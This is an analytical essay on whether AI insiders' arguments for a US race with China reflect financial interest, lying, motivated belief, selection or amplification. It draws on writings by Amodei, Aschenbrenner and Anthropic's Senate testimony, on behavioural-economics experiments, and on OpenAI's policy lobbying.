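# Financial and institutional incentives behind AI insiders' talk of a race with China

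## Race rhetoric, safety-minded insiders and the charge against them

National-race rhetoric is public argument that one's country, usually the United States, must build advanced AI before a rival, usually China, does. Politicians and defence officials argue this way, as one would expect. It is more surprising when people who made their names by warning that advanced AI might slip out of human control do so, because they seem to be urging haste with the technology they fear. Critics' explanation is that the speakers' employers and investors stood to gain. People on both sides tend to conflate whether the record supports that explanation with how much it would matter if it did.

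A handful of companies build the most capable AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini; Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. Several of these companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do almost any intellectual job a person can, and then superintelligence, which would outdo the best humans at nearly everything. People in the industry have long worried about such systems. Musk and Sam Altman helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit partly because they didn't trust Google with the technology. In 2021 Dario Amodei and a group of fellow OpenAI researchers left after a bitter dispute with its leadership and founded Anthropic, which they presented as the company that would put safety first.

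The AI industry employs, at senior levels, people known for their concern about AI risk. The term safety-affiliated insider covers anyone with that reputation who works or has worked at a company building the most capable models. It does not imply that the person is right or sincere. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, is clearly one. At OpenAI he oversaw safety research and co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. Leopold Aschenbrenner is another. According to course material from Aalborg University, he was a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems smarter than people, and OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns. He later founded an investment fund.

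Tarun Chhabra is harder to classify. He is Anthropic's head of national security, and his public role is in security policy rather than AI risk. His Senate testimony counts as the considered position of a company founded by safety-minded people, which is not quite the same as the view of a safety researcher. Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI and then went to lead AI development at Meta, have also made race arguments, but they are better treated as comparisons. Altman has talked about AI risk for years, so one could reasonably count him among the safety-minded insiders. But he made his career as an investor and executive, and few people see him as a reluctant safety researcher when he talks about China. If people with a similar financial stake and little reputation for worrying about AI risk make much the same argument, that is some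 evidence that the worry doesn't produce it.

Halt advocates want an enforced international agreement to stop the development of superhuman AI. They include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose best-known figures are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and PauseAI, a campaign group that organises protests and lobbies politicians. Their concern is that engineers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, but do not write its goals into it and cannot reliably identify them afterwards. MIRI has worked for two decades on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend, and its leaders think the effort is close to hopeless with present methods. If they are right, a system far more capable than people and with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and it would not matter which country built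 it first because neither could control it. They want a treaty because if one company or country stopped alone, the others would continue.

### What the insiders wrote

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good AI might do for health and poverty, but it later turns to international conflict. Amodei thinks nothing about AI structurally favours democracy or peace, and that it gives autocrats better tools for propaganda and surveillance. He therefore argues that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. His "current guess" is an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures the AI supply chain, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it,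 somewhat as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s offered civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would grow more isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal.

Amodei writes of democracies, not of the United States alone, and his reason for wanting a lead is political: he finds AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate". The danger of losing control of the AI itself is not part of his argument in the entente passage. He adds that the plan needs close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments. A critic will point to that sentence and to the fact that Anthropic's business depends on scaling quickly. But the strategy would need both cooperation and fast scaling whoever had proposed it, so the overlap shows only that Anthropic's interests coincide with Amodei's argument.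 After the AI Action Summit in Paris, Anthropic as a company listed "the need for democracies to keep the lead" among the subjects that the next summit should take up, alongside AI's risks and economic effects.

Four months before Amodei's essay, Aschenbrenner had gone much further in *Situational Awareness*. "The United States must win", he writes in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, and he supports this with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 dead, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists, so a lead of only one to three years could open a gap just as wide, perhaps wide enough to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

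He also thinks China can catch up. In his view, it can make chips good enough for very large training runs. In a decade it has added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Its spies could steal the algorithms it lacks, because security at the American laboratories is poor. If the Chinese Communist Party won the race, an army and police force of obedient machines would remove the usual ways dictatorships end.

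Aschenbrenner turns to safety only after this. He regards a close race as the worst case, since each side would rush through the most dangerous period for fear of the other. A country two years ahead could use part of its lead for safety, for instance by slowing down for six months at a critical point or moving a large share of its computing power into alignment research, but a two-month lead would leave no margin for this. He calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because, if a few months of secret work on AI could win everything, every party would have reason to cheat and to expect cheating. Arms control in the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by keeping some extra ones gained little. In his plan, a deal with China comes once it is clear that America will win, and it would offer non-interference and a share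 of the benefits in exchange for common safety rules.

Aschenbrenner and the halt advocates both think that a neck-and-neck race could end in catastrophe. They disagree about whether governments could enforce a treaty and whether a long lead would help, which depends on whether two years would be enough to solve alignment. A weakness in Aschenbrenner's case is that in June 2024 he was partly describing a race he expected but did not yet see. He writes about what will happen "if and when" the Chinese leadership wakes up to AGI. Telling Washington that it must win could help to bring that race about, though it is hard to know how much his essay did.

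*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* compares Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's arguments with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to make complete world domination possible. People who argue for racing seldom use that phrase. It describes Aschenbrenner's position fairly well, since he expects a lead of a couple of years to bring complete dominance. Amodei's position is milder, though adversaries might not see much difference, since he asks for "robust military superiority" and hopes that they will choose to stop competing.

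By the end of 2025 the argument had become formal company testimony. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee that "the race is ours to lose". He divided the contest into building the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them at home, above all in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. His main point was that access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, was the largest factor under American control that could let China close the gap. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, with production likely a hundred times as large.

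Chhabra's requests were specific:

- strict export controls on AI chips, covering the H200 class as well as the newer Blackwell class;
- tighter American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment;
- an end to the loopholes through which Chinese companies rent computing power abroad or use American models remotely;
- voluntary standards for "trusted AI", which he expected to turn allied markets towards American models.

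The "we" in this testimony is narrower than Amodei's. The testimony still mentions allies, but its stated aim is "American dominance in AI", and the product for export is American models on American chips in American data centres. It treats AI risk mostly as a Chinese problem. Chhabra lists misaligned behaviour among the dangers of Chinese models and faults the leading Chinese laboratories for not routinely publishing tests for it. He also describes a spying campaign in which, by Anthropic's assessment, hackers working for the Chinese state used Anthropic's own coding tool against about 30 organisations, with the AI carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Chhabra offers this as evidence of what is at stake in the race, though a halt advocate could point out that the hackers used an American model.

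### The charge, premise by premise

Critics rarely lay the accusation out in full, and it is easier to test when someone does. It has five parts:

1. Safety-affiliated insiders urged a race with China.
2. They, their employers or their investors gained if people believed them.
3. That gain helps to explain why they said it, or why so many people heard it.
4. Their word on the subject therefore deserves less trust.
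5. The race therefore does not justify building superhuman AI.

Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's texts are both national-race rhetoric by the definition above, because both men say that their side must reach powerful AI first. They could dispute even this opening claim on the grounds that they asked for a lead, and that Aschenbrenner warned at length against a close race. That fairly describes what they want, but a country cannot take a lead over a rival without trying to go faster than the rival. Supporting export controls is not necessarily race rhetoric, since someone can want to keep chips out of China in order to slow everybody down.

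The claim that insiders gain from talk of a race also depends on a benefit that comes specifically from belief in the race, such as a rule that Congress drops, a defence contract or a higher share price. An AI company's revenue alone doesn't support the claim, because the company makes money from selling AI whatever anyone believes about China. The benefits go to different people, so an essayist with no employer might gain nothing from a defence contract that is worth a great deal to his former colleagues.

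The claim that financial gain explains the rhetoric can mean two different things. The prospect of money may have changed what the speakers said, or they may have said the same things anyway and reached a larger audience because of money. A company can give a sincere person a platform because it likes their conclusions. Evidence that money enlarged a speaker's audience is therefore not evidence that it changed their opinion, though critics of the industry sometimes treat it as if it were.

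The more an argument relies on trust in the person making it, the more doubts about that person should weaken it. Anyone can check Aschenbrenner's figures for Chinese electricity, or look at the history of arms control and decide whether his comparison holds, so his reputation hardly matters there. An insider's reputation matters much more for claims about how soon superintelligence will come, or how much safety work a two-year lead would allow, because outsiders have little to check those claims against.

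The weakest step is the last, to the claim that the race does not justify building. Even if every race advocate were corrupt, someone could still think that America should build, because China might be close behind and it might be terrible for its government to have superintelligence first. Rejecting the race as a justification requires a separate argument, such as MIRI's claim that no builder could control the result, or evidence that China is not really racing. Halt advocates have arguments of that kind and do not need the charge about money.

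The same reasoning would apply to MIRI and PauseAI, which depend on donors who give because they are alarmed, and to Yudkowsky and Soares, who have sold a book on the subject. The sums are tiny next to an AI company's, but if a private interest is enough to make a speaker less credible, it must make them at least slightly less credible too.

### Who makes the charge

The best-known replies to the entente strategy address its merits as strategy. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls it "fundamentally flawed" and says it works against American national security whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. That argument does not depend on Amodei's financial interests. Elsewhere, Tegmark comes closer to the question of motive when he describes a split in the AI safety community. He labels one camp "Race to superintelligence safely" and says its members typically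 believe that superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better for their own side, such as their own company, to be the one in the race. He presents this as a habit of thought, and his description does not require a financial motive.

The complaint from the left is about ideology. In *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, the magazine Current Affairs attacked Amodei for working to perfect a terrible power and hand it to the American military. The essay traces the danger to his belief in free-market capitalism and nationalism, and argues that hostility to China makes the conflict he fears more likely. Yet it also counts him among the most thoughtful and risk-aware technology bosses. If his fault is that he believes these things, he is not saying them merely for money, so the ideological charge somewhat weakens the financial one.

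Press coverage discusses the money more directly. In its report on *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's companion essay to *Machines of Loving Grace*, the technology news site The Decoder noted that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with the defence and data company Palantir. These complaints don't fit together well, because the first is about Anthropic's warnings of AI risk, which could lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, while the contract and the partnership are what one would cite against its talk of China. Michael Froman, interviewing Amodei for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, raised the general suspicion without endorsing it, saying that a cynic would call the company's mission "all marketing".

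Critics of Anthropic within the safety community have built a longer case, mostly about its conduct. They argue that its founders sped up the development of large language models, first at OpenAI and then at their own company, and justified this with safety reasons that do not hold up. They say that early investors came away believing Anthropic would not push the frontier, and that it later did. They accuse it of working to weaken safety bills. They also argue that a company that must keep raising billions will find reasons to please its investors. Several of these critics want development to stop, so some halt advocates do make the financial charge, although MIRI does not use it in its argument for a halt. The sources here are too few to show which camp makes the charge most often.

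Others in the same debates find the crude version of the charge far-fetched, because a person who believes that misaligned AI could kill everyone, himself included, has little reason to risk it for more money. This is a decent argument against deliberate deception, but it applies less to someone who has convinced himself that the risk is manageable as long as his own company is ahead.

### The insiders' short answer

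When Froman raised the cynic's view, Amodei began his reply with the founders' departure from OpenAI. Elsewhere in the texts, insiders argue that rivals will build the technology whether or not the safety-minded take part, so the choice is about who leads, and that a lead held by people who care about safety can allow for caution later. This only partly answers the charge. It gives a reason for the race that does not depend on anyone's profit, but a self-interested company would give the same reason, and nobody can yet check whether the promised caution will follow.

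Chhabra told the senators that Anthropic had placed national security above its "near-term profit interest" in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that have majority owners based in China or another restricted region. Turning customers away costs money, but "near-term" leaves room for a longer-term interest. In the same testimony he asked Congress and the administration to consider similar limits for the whole sector, which would impose on Anthropic's competitors a cost that it already bears. Amodei has since gone beyond the transparency laws that Anthropic backed in 2025 and asked for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", modeled on the rules for cars, aircraft and medicines. He would have had no obvious reason to ask for that if he were using China only to keep the government away from his business.

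## Lying, motivated belief, selection and amplification

The charge that AI insiders talk about a race with China for the money is sometimes an accusation of lying. It might also be partly right about an executive who sincerely believes what he or she says, because money can affect what people come to believe, whom a company hires and which of its people the public hears. Each of these is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

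| Explanation | What it claims | Evidence that would support it | Would proof of sincerity refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | The speaker does not believe it | Private words or actions that contradict the public ones | Yes |
| Motivated belief | The speaker believes it partly because the belief is useful or comfortable | The view changed once the interest appeared, and similar people without the interest did not change theirs | No |
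| Selection | The company hires and keeps people who believe it | Recruits held the view already, and people who rejected it stayed away or left | No |
| Amplification | The company gives believers a larger audience | Staff who agree with the company get platforms that equally qualified dissenters do not | No |

People who defend Amodei often say that he plainly believes what he writes. If they are right, critics should stop calling him a liar, but his sincerity doesn't rule out motivated belief, selection or amplification. Likewise, proof that a company prefers to hire people who fear China doesn't show that anyone is lying.

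### Lying

A speaker lies about the race if they say America must reach advanced AI before China but don't believe it. Being wrong isn't lying, and neither is leaving out the counterarguments. Exaggeration is harder to classify. Someone who tells a Senate committee that China is about to catch up, while privately giving it a one-in-three chance, has lied about their confidence even though their worry is real.

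The best evidence of whether a speaker believes what he says would be private, such as an email that calls China a useful story for Washington. Behaviour can also be evidence. If an executive warned of Chinese spies and then refused to pay for basic security, it would be hard to believe he meant the warning. Acting on a stated belief when it costs the speaker money is some evidence that the belief is real.

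Few of Anthropic's harsher critics accuse Amodei of lying about the race with China. Some call his statements propaganda but add that propaganda can be true. One is about 80 per cent sure that he thinks pausing and cooperation are bad ideas, but suspects that he is less dismissive of them in private. That suspicion is a guess, not based on any private statement. The entente passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* is more hedged than a cynical sales pitch would need to be. Sustaining a lie would also require many colleagues to keep quiet, and people in the industry fairly often resign and publish their complaints.

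### Motivated belief

A motivated belief is sincere, but the person holds it partly because it is useful or comfortable. Such a belief can form without a deliberate choice. People who spend their days arguing one side of a case learn its arguments better, look harder for flaws in the other side, and eventually find their own side more convincing. The rewards can also be social or personal. An AI researcher who concluded that the company should shut down would have to tell close friends that their work was harmful, and might have to think less of how they themselves had spent the last five years.

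Experimenters have studied this for decades, and one of their best-known designs uses a lawsuit. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, 1995) reports an experiment in which 94 pairs of students received the same case. One student in each pair played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver he was suing. According to the economist David Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), both students read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and knew that the other had the same pages. Each then guessed what a Texas judge had awarded after reading the same material, with a $1 bonus for a guess within $5,000, and said what settlement a neutral outsider would think fair. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid pretend legal fees for every five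 minutes of delay. If they failed to settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

The experimenters varied only the point at which people learned which side they were on. Half the pairs knew before they read the testimony, and the other half found out after they had read it and made their guesses. Among the pairs who knew from the start, plaintiffs guessed $18,555 more than defendants on average. Among the rest the gap was $6,936, which must be chance, since nobody in that group knew their side when they guessed. Negotiations failed for 28 per cent of the pairs who knew their side early and 6 per cent of the others.

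Lying is a poor explanation of this result, because the guess was not a bargaining move and an honest one earned slightly more money, though a dollar is a weak incentive to be careful. The timing suggests that people read the testimony differently once they had a side, and that it is easier to read in a biased way than to revise a fair estimate afterwards.

Three of the same researchers, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, later tested a remedy in *Creating Convergence* (1997). They recruited 98 business students at Chicago and Pennsylvania, whose results counted towards their course grade. In the ordinary version of the exercise, plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions differed by $21,783 on average. When participants were asked to write down the weaknesses in their own case before predicting, the gap fell to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 per cent to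 4 per cent.

Simply warning people about the bias had not worked in the team's earlier research. People who heard the warning expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. People who worry about AI often know a lot about motivated reasoning, but on this evidence that may not protect them much. A written list of the weak points in their own case might help more, and it would give outsiders something to check.

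The original finding has held up only moderately well. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found that people settled less often when they knew their roles from the start. But the effect was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis, which weighs the old and new data together, leaned towards no effect. They still judged the replication successful. People's tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for all of the drop in settlements, which supports the original explanation quite well.

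#### Debaters who drew a side at random

Students in a mock lawsuit differ greatly from executives arguing about China. University debaters are a little closer, because they are practised at persuasion and care about winning. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, across 19 motions on topics such as migration and the regulation of technology companies. The organisers randomly assigned each team a side and gave it 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the researchers asked the debaters three kinds of question.

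Debaters first estimated how likely a relevant factual claim was to be true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, for instance, the claim was that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen area. The debaters then estimated how likely their side was to win in the other rooms, where other people were debating the same motion. This measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own speaking. Finally, they divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. They could win money for accurate answers to the factual and forecasting questions.

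Within fifteen minutes, the two sides' factual beliefs had diverged by 7.2 points on a 100-point scale, and their confidence in the case by 5.9 points. Both sides moved about equally, so a typical debater's beliefs shifted by roughly half that much. The two sides' donations did not clearly differ before the debate but differed slightly afterwards.

Other results from the same study matter more for AI:

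- An hour of hearing the other side did not bring beliefs together, and most of the effect on factual beliefs was still there the next day.
- A tenfold increase in the prize for accuracy, from 5 to 50 euros, made no clear difference.
- Experienced debaters shifted about half as much as the others on matters of fact, but just as much in their confidence in the case.
- Debaters whose beliefs happened to match the side they had drawn scored higher, so there is some advantage in believing what one has to say.

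By analogy, an experienced AI executive might get the number of Chinese chips right and still be too sure that it proves his case.

The effect is modest, at about 21 per cent of the average in comparable laboratory studies, according to Schwardmann and colleagues. They suggest that those studies may have used unusually divisive topics or that journals may favour large results. They may slightly overstate the contrast. Their summary lists the effect in the 1995 lawsuit as $25,491, and they appear to have added the gaps in the two groups when they should have subtracted one from the other.

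#### Where money comes in

The debaters wanted to win, and nobody paid them to hold an opinion. The study is therefore about the effect of arguing for a side, and it applies just as well to people who argue for a halt. For many years, MIRI's staff have argued that advanced AI is likely to be lethal, in front of audiences that often disagreed. Two decades of this might have shifted their beliefs, since 15 minutes of preparation can shift a debater's. A critic who uses the study against Anthropic but not against MIRI is being selective.

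Experiments that pay people to persuade others are closer to what AI insiders are accused of. In one by Chen and Gesche, included in a literature survey by Schwardmann and colleagues, 99 people played a game about financial advice. Those who could earn a commission for recommending a particular asset were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. Lying doesn't easily explain this, because their own money was at stake. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people took an intelligence test and then bet on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well became more confident that they had. Confidence also made them more persuasive, so overconfidence could earn them enough to cover what it lost them on their bets.

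More money does not always produce more belief, though. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had people do a dull task and then tell someone else that it was enjoyable. People paid $1 to say so later rated the task 1.8 points higher, on a scale from minus 5 to 5, than an unpaid comparison group. People paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, while people paid $1 justified the lie by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad. The samples were tiny and nobody was paid for an accurate rating, so firm conclusions would be rash. Still, the experiment suggests that a highly paid lobbyist could repeat the company line for years without believing it, while an idealistic researcher who took the job for the mission would feel more need to be persuaded.

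### Analysts and drug trials

Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 students at twelve American law schools, write that earlier research found both practising lawyers and students prone to overconfidence and self-serving ideas of fairness when they represent a client. The record of stock analysts is a larger and more public test of whether professionals with reputations to protect are less biased.

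When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter manages the sale for a fee. The same bank usually employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Roni Michaely and Kent Womack, 1999) compared these analysts' "buy" recommendations with those of analysts at banks that had not managed the sale. Shares that the underwriters' analysts recommended did worse before the recommendation, when it came out and afterwards. Investors seemed to allow for some of the bias but not all of it.

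This is strong evidence that a financial interest can damage professional advice, but it doesn't show how, because four explanations could produce the same numbers. The analysts may have privately thought some of the shares they recommended were poor. They may have talked themselves into liking their bank's clients. Or a company may have picked the bank whose analyst already liked it best, in which case the analyst was sincere and the damage came from the company's choice of bank. The bank also had every reason to publicise the favourable reports.

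Medicine offers a similar example at the level of institutions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, pooled 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27 per cent more often and favourable overall conclusions 34 per cent more often. The usual checks on trial quality did not explain the difference, and industry-funded trials did somewhat better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

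So the slant seems to come from how trials are chosen, designed and published, rather than from sloppy or fraudulent experiments. A sponsor can compare its drug with a weak alternative, or be slow to publish a disappointing result. Some of the slant may be innocent, since a company has little reason to pay for a trial of a drug that it expects to fail. Even if all the scientists are honest, the published record will still favor the sponsor. The more careful critics of AI companies have something similar in mind.

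### What carries over to AI insiders

In the lawsuit and debating experiments, the experimenters could be confident about cause and effect because they assigned people a side to argue. AI insiders chose their employers, so if Anthropic's staff are keener on a race than academics are, the job may have changed their minds, or they may have taken it because of what they already thought. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they removed that choice.

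The size of the effect also cannot be extrapolated to a career. A shift of a few points after 15 minutes would not convince someone who thinks a race would be a catastrophe that America must win it. Years of repetition might do much more, or the effect might level off after a week. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to careers and keeping them there for a decade, which no experiment could do.

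Fear of dying gives insiders a far stronger reason to get the answer right than a debater with 50 euros at stake has, but it restrains motivated belief in most employees less than one might expect. A junior engineer's opinion hardly changes whether the company builds the technology, so a comfortable mistake barely affects that engineer's own risk of dying. A chief executive's mistake could be fatal to the executive, who also has the largest financial stake, the most friends at the company and the most to admit if the whole project was wrong. It is difficult to say whether fear or these pressures would have more influence on the executive's beliefs.

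The most important difference is probably that claims about superintelligence can't be checked soon. The students in the lawsuit could eventually learn the judge's figure, and investors could watch a share price fall, but nobody will soon learn whether a two-year American lead would have been enough to make superintelligence safe. Babcock and her co-authors doubted that even lawyers, who do get verdicts, would learn from experience, because they would need to lose repeatedly by more than they expected and then blame their own judgement rather than an unfair judge.

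The experiments make it plausible that insiders' views lean somewhat towards their employers' interests, but they come nowhere near proving that any particular insider holds his views because of money.

### Selection

Selection can produce agreement without anyone changing their mind. Someone who believes building superhuman AI is wrong is unlikely to found a company that builds it or apply to work at one. Employees who hold this belief, or come to hold it later, may leave. After a few years, the people who remain will mostly agree that building it is justified, and each of them may have reached that opinion independently and honestly.

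The direct evidence from inside the companies is thin. One long-standing participant in debates among AI safety researchers says that people historically gave the need to beat China as one of the main reasons for Anthropic's capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more powerful. The same person says that Amodei has long been hawkish on China. This is hearsay, since the person was relying on what many others had said and was only about 80 per cent confident.

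If the account is right, it fits selection fairly well, because people who heard China given as the reason to build powerful AI and found it absurd would have been less likely to join. But it also fits motivated belief, because founders who feared powerful AI badly needed a reason to build it, and China was a respectable one. Knowing when the founders began giving this reason would help to distinguish the two explanations. If they were already giving it when they left OpenAI, before Anthropic had large government contracts to protect, then the contracts did not give them the idea. They could still have had a financial motive, since founders own shares from the beginning.

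Some critics go further and say that Anthropic does more than any other company to attract people who fear human extinction, then gives them financial reasons to endorse its course and keep their doubts to themselves. They argue that this makes it more harmful than a company whose staff never cared, because it absorbs people who might otherwise have opposed the whole enterprise. This complaint conflates several things. If new employees come to agree with the company, that is either motivated belief or ordinary persuasion by good arguments. If they keep their doubts but stop voicing them, the company has changed only what the public hears.

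People may join Anthropic because they already accept the insiders' argument that rivals will build the technology regardless. That argument gives them a strong reason to work there, and they don't need the salary to convince them of it. There is some evidence for this. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has supplied many people and much of the money for AI safety. One participant remembers "we need to beat China" as the mainstream position in the movement just before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Another remembers it differently, and both offer only impressions. If the first is right, many of Anthropic's early staff could have believed the argument before they joined.

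Several observers say that many safety-minded people who work on policy in Washington are also hawkish on China, even though they have no shares in an AI company. One explanation is that a reputation for being soft on China hurts people's careers in Washington, so those who spend time there adopt the local view. If so, this is also motivated belief, but the motive is career prospects rather than equity. Others recall that researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank with links to the same movement, spent much of their early effort correcting exaggerated claims about Chinese AI, even while some of them supported export controls. This evidence is anecdotal and mixed, but it suggests that safety-minded people can favour a race without holding company equity.

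Aschenbrenner is a poor example of selection, at least by OpenAI, because a company that wanted employees who feared China would presumably not have fired him.

Better evidence would not be hard to collect. A researcher could ask people with job offers from AI companies about their views on China before they accept or decline, and ask again two years later. A difference at the start between those who accepted and those who declined would indicate selection, while a difference that appeared only later would more likely be caused by the job. Even the public writings of a few dozen employees from before they were hired would be better evidence than the recollections now being exchanged.

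### Amplification

Amplification concerns only the size of a speaker's audience. It is easy to confuse with selection, since a company can promote someone by giving them a more senior job or by publicizing their views. Making a hawk head of policy is selection, because it changes who helps run the company. If the company then pays for the hawk to appear at conferences, it is amplifying views the hawk already held, and more outsiders hear them.

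Suppose a hundred well-informed people are evenly split over whether America should race China. AI companies put the fifty who say yes on stage ten times as often as the other fifty get there on their own. Someone who counts appearances will think experts favour a race by ten to one, even though every speaker is honest and nobody has changed their mind.

AI companies almost certainly practise a mild form of selection by choosing spokespeople who agree with them. Chhabra's job includes putting Anthropic's case on national security, and no company would send a witness to the Senate who thought its case was mistaken. Drug companies and trade unions select spokespeople in the same way, as do groups that favour a treaty, such as MIRI and PauseAI. The practice would be worth complaining about if there were a large gap between what an organisation's people think and what it lets the public hear.

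One of the critics who speak of propaganda defines it as spreading a message because it is useful, whether or not it is true. The critic's example is a wartime poster that tells citizens their country needs them. The country may really need them, but the government would have printed the poster either way. The critic objects that senior people at Anthropic often treat building advanced AI as inevitable and seldom explain in public why it is right to speed it up. One reply is that the whole field has argued about this for years, so a chief executive needn't repeat the argument in every essay. That seems fair for any single essay, but less convincing for a company's entire output if the explanation never appears anywhere.

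To show amplification, a critic would have to compare how a company treats employees who disagree with one another. The critic would need to know, for example, whether the press office helped one of them place an article and told another to wait, or whether the company's blog reflects the range of opinion in its staff surveys. Outsiders rarely know this. Speeches by people who agree with the company cannot settle it, because they would look the same if no dissenter had ever asked for a platform.

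### One employee, four explanations

Ruth, a hypothetical researcher, wrote a doctoral thesis on alignment and joined an American AI company in 2022, with part of her pay in shares. In 2025, when those shares were worth several million dollars, she published a newspaper article arguing that the United States must reach superintelligence before China. Her employer circulated the article and took her to Washington to brief congressional staff.

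Any of the four explanations could account for Ruth's article. She may think that China is no threat and have written what her employer wanted. She may have come to believe the argument because rejecting it would have meant thinking badly of her work and giving up her shares. The company may have hired her in 2022 because she already thought this way. Or its employees may hold many different opinions, and the press office may have chosen to circulate only her article.

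If an AI insider sent her sister a message saying that the China argument is nonsense but is well received in Washington, the message would show that she lied. Without evidence like that, the best source is her old writing. If she made the same argument as a student in 2019, when she had no shares or job offer, then she did not adopt it because of the shares. Selection becomes a more likely explanation, especially if her interviewers asked about China and rejected candidates who gave the opposite answer.

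Suppose instead that she opposed a race until 2024. That would look like motivated belief, but she might have changed her mind because Chinese models improved. Her friends from graduate school who stayed in universities saw the same models. If they changed their minds too, they were probably all responding to the evidence. If only those with shares did, the shares become a better explanation. But colleagues also hear each other's arguments all day, and the friends who joined the company may have been the easiest to convince.

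Whether the company amplified Ruth's message selectively depends on how it treated an equally senior colleague who wrote an article in favour of a treaty with China. It was favouring Ruth's message if it asked the colleague not to publish, but not if it circulated the colleague's article and took its writer to Washington too. Ruth's own history is almost irrelevant to this question. A reader of her article could probably find her student writing in an afternoon, but would have no way of knowing that the colleague's article existed.

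## What AI companies gain in policy from a national race

Gains that depend on belief in a race are easiest to find in lobbying, because companies put their requests to the government in writing and give reasons for them. Early in 2025 the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan, a national strategy for the technology. Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, responded for the company with five proposals and gave competition with China as a reason for each (Lehane, 2025).

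Lehane's job is politics, so his letter is evidence of what OpenAI wanted but only weak evidence of what its researchers believed. Other companies made similar arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) compares the letter with submissions from Anthropic, which also wrote about China's advances, and Google, which wrote more vaguely of a "global AI competition".

### Five requests

Controls on chip exports depend on belief in a race more than the other requests do. If it made no difference which country led in AI, Washington would have much less reason to stop American companies selling chips to China. OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from the controls because their Chinese competitors get less computing power, and they lose little because they buy chips rather than sell them. Chhabra was fairly open about the commercial side in his Senate testimony for Anthropic, complaining that Chinese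 laboratories "freeload" on American ones through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

Lehane's version reads more like a sales plan. He wanted Washington to sort the world into three tiers, bar China and its close partners from American AI, and help American companies win customers almost everywhere else. He called the world outside China's circle the "Total Addressable Market", a phrase start-ups use with investors to describe everyone who might buy their product. He also asked the government to coordinate global bans on chips from the Chinese technology company Huawei and to lift the caps on how much computing power friendly countries could buy.

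Lehane wanted the government to protect AI companies' ability to train models on copyrighted work. American law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use", and copyright owners dispute whether training qualifies. Lehane argued that Chinese developers would ignore copyright and probably had the same data already, so strict rules would handicap only American companies. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes OpenAI's stronger claim that without fair use "the race for AI is effectively over". Google asked for similar protection and, according to Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan*, complained that privacy law as well as copyright could limit access to training data.

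Even if the race argument is right and American companies need the data, they don't necessarily need it for free. Congress could let them train on anything and make them pay authors a set fee. When the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Washington with its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI and Meta gained a new argument for policies that, as Platformer points out, they had already lobbied for.

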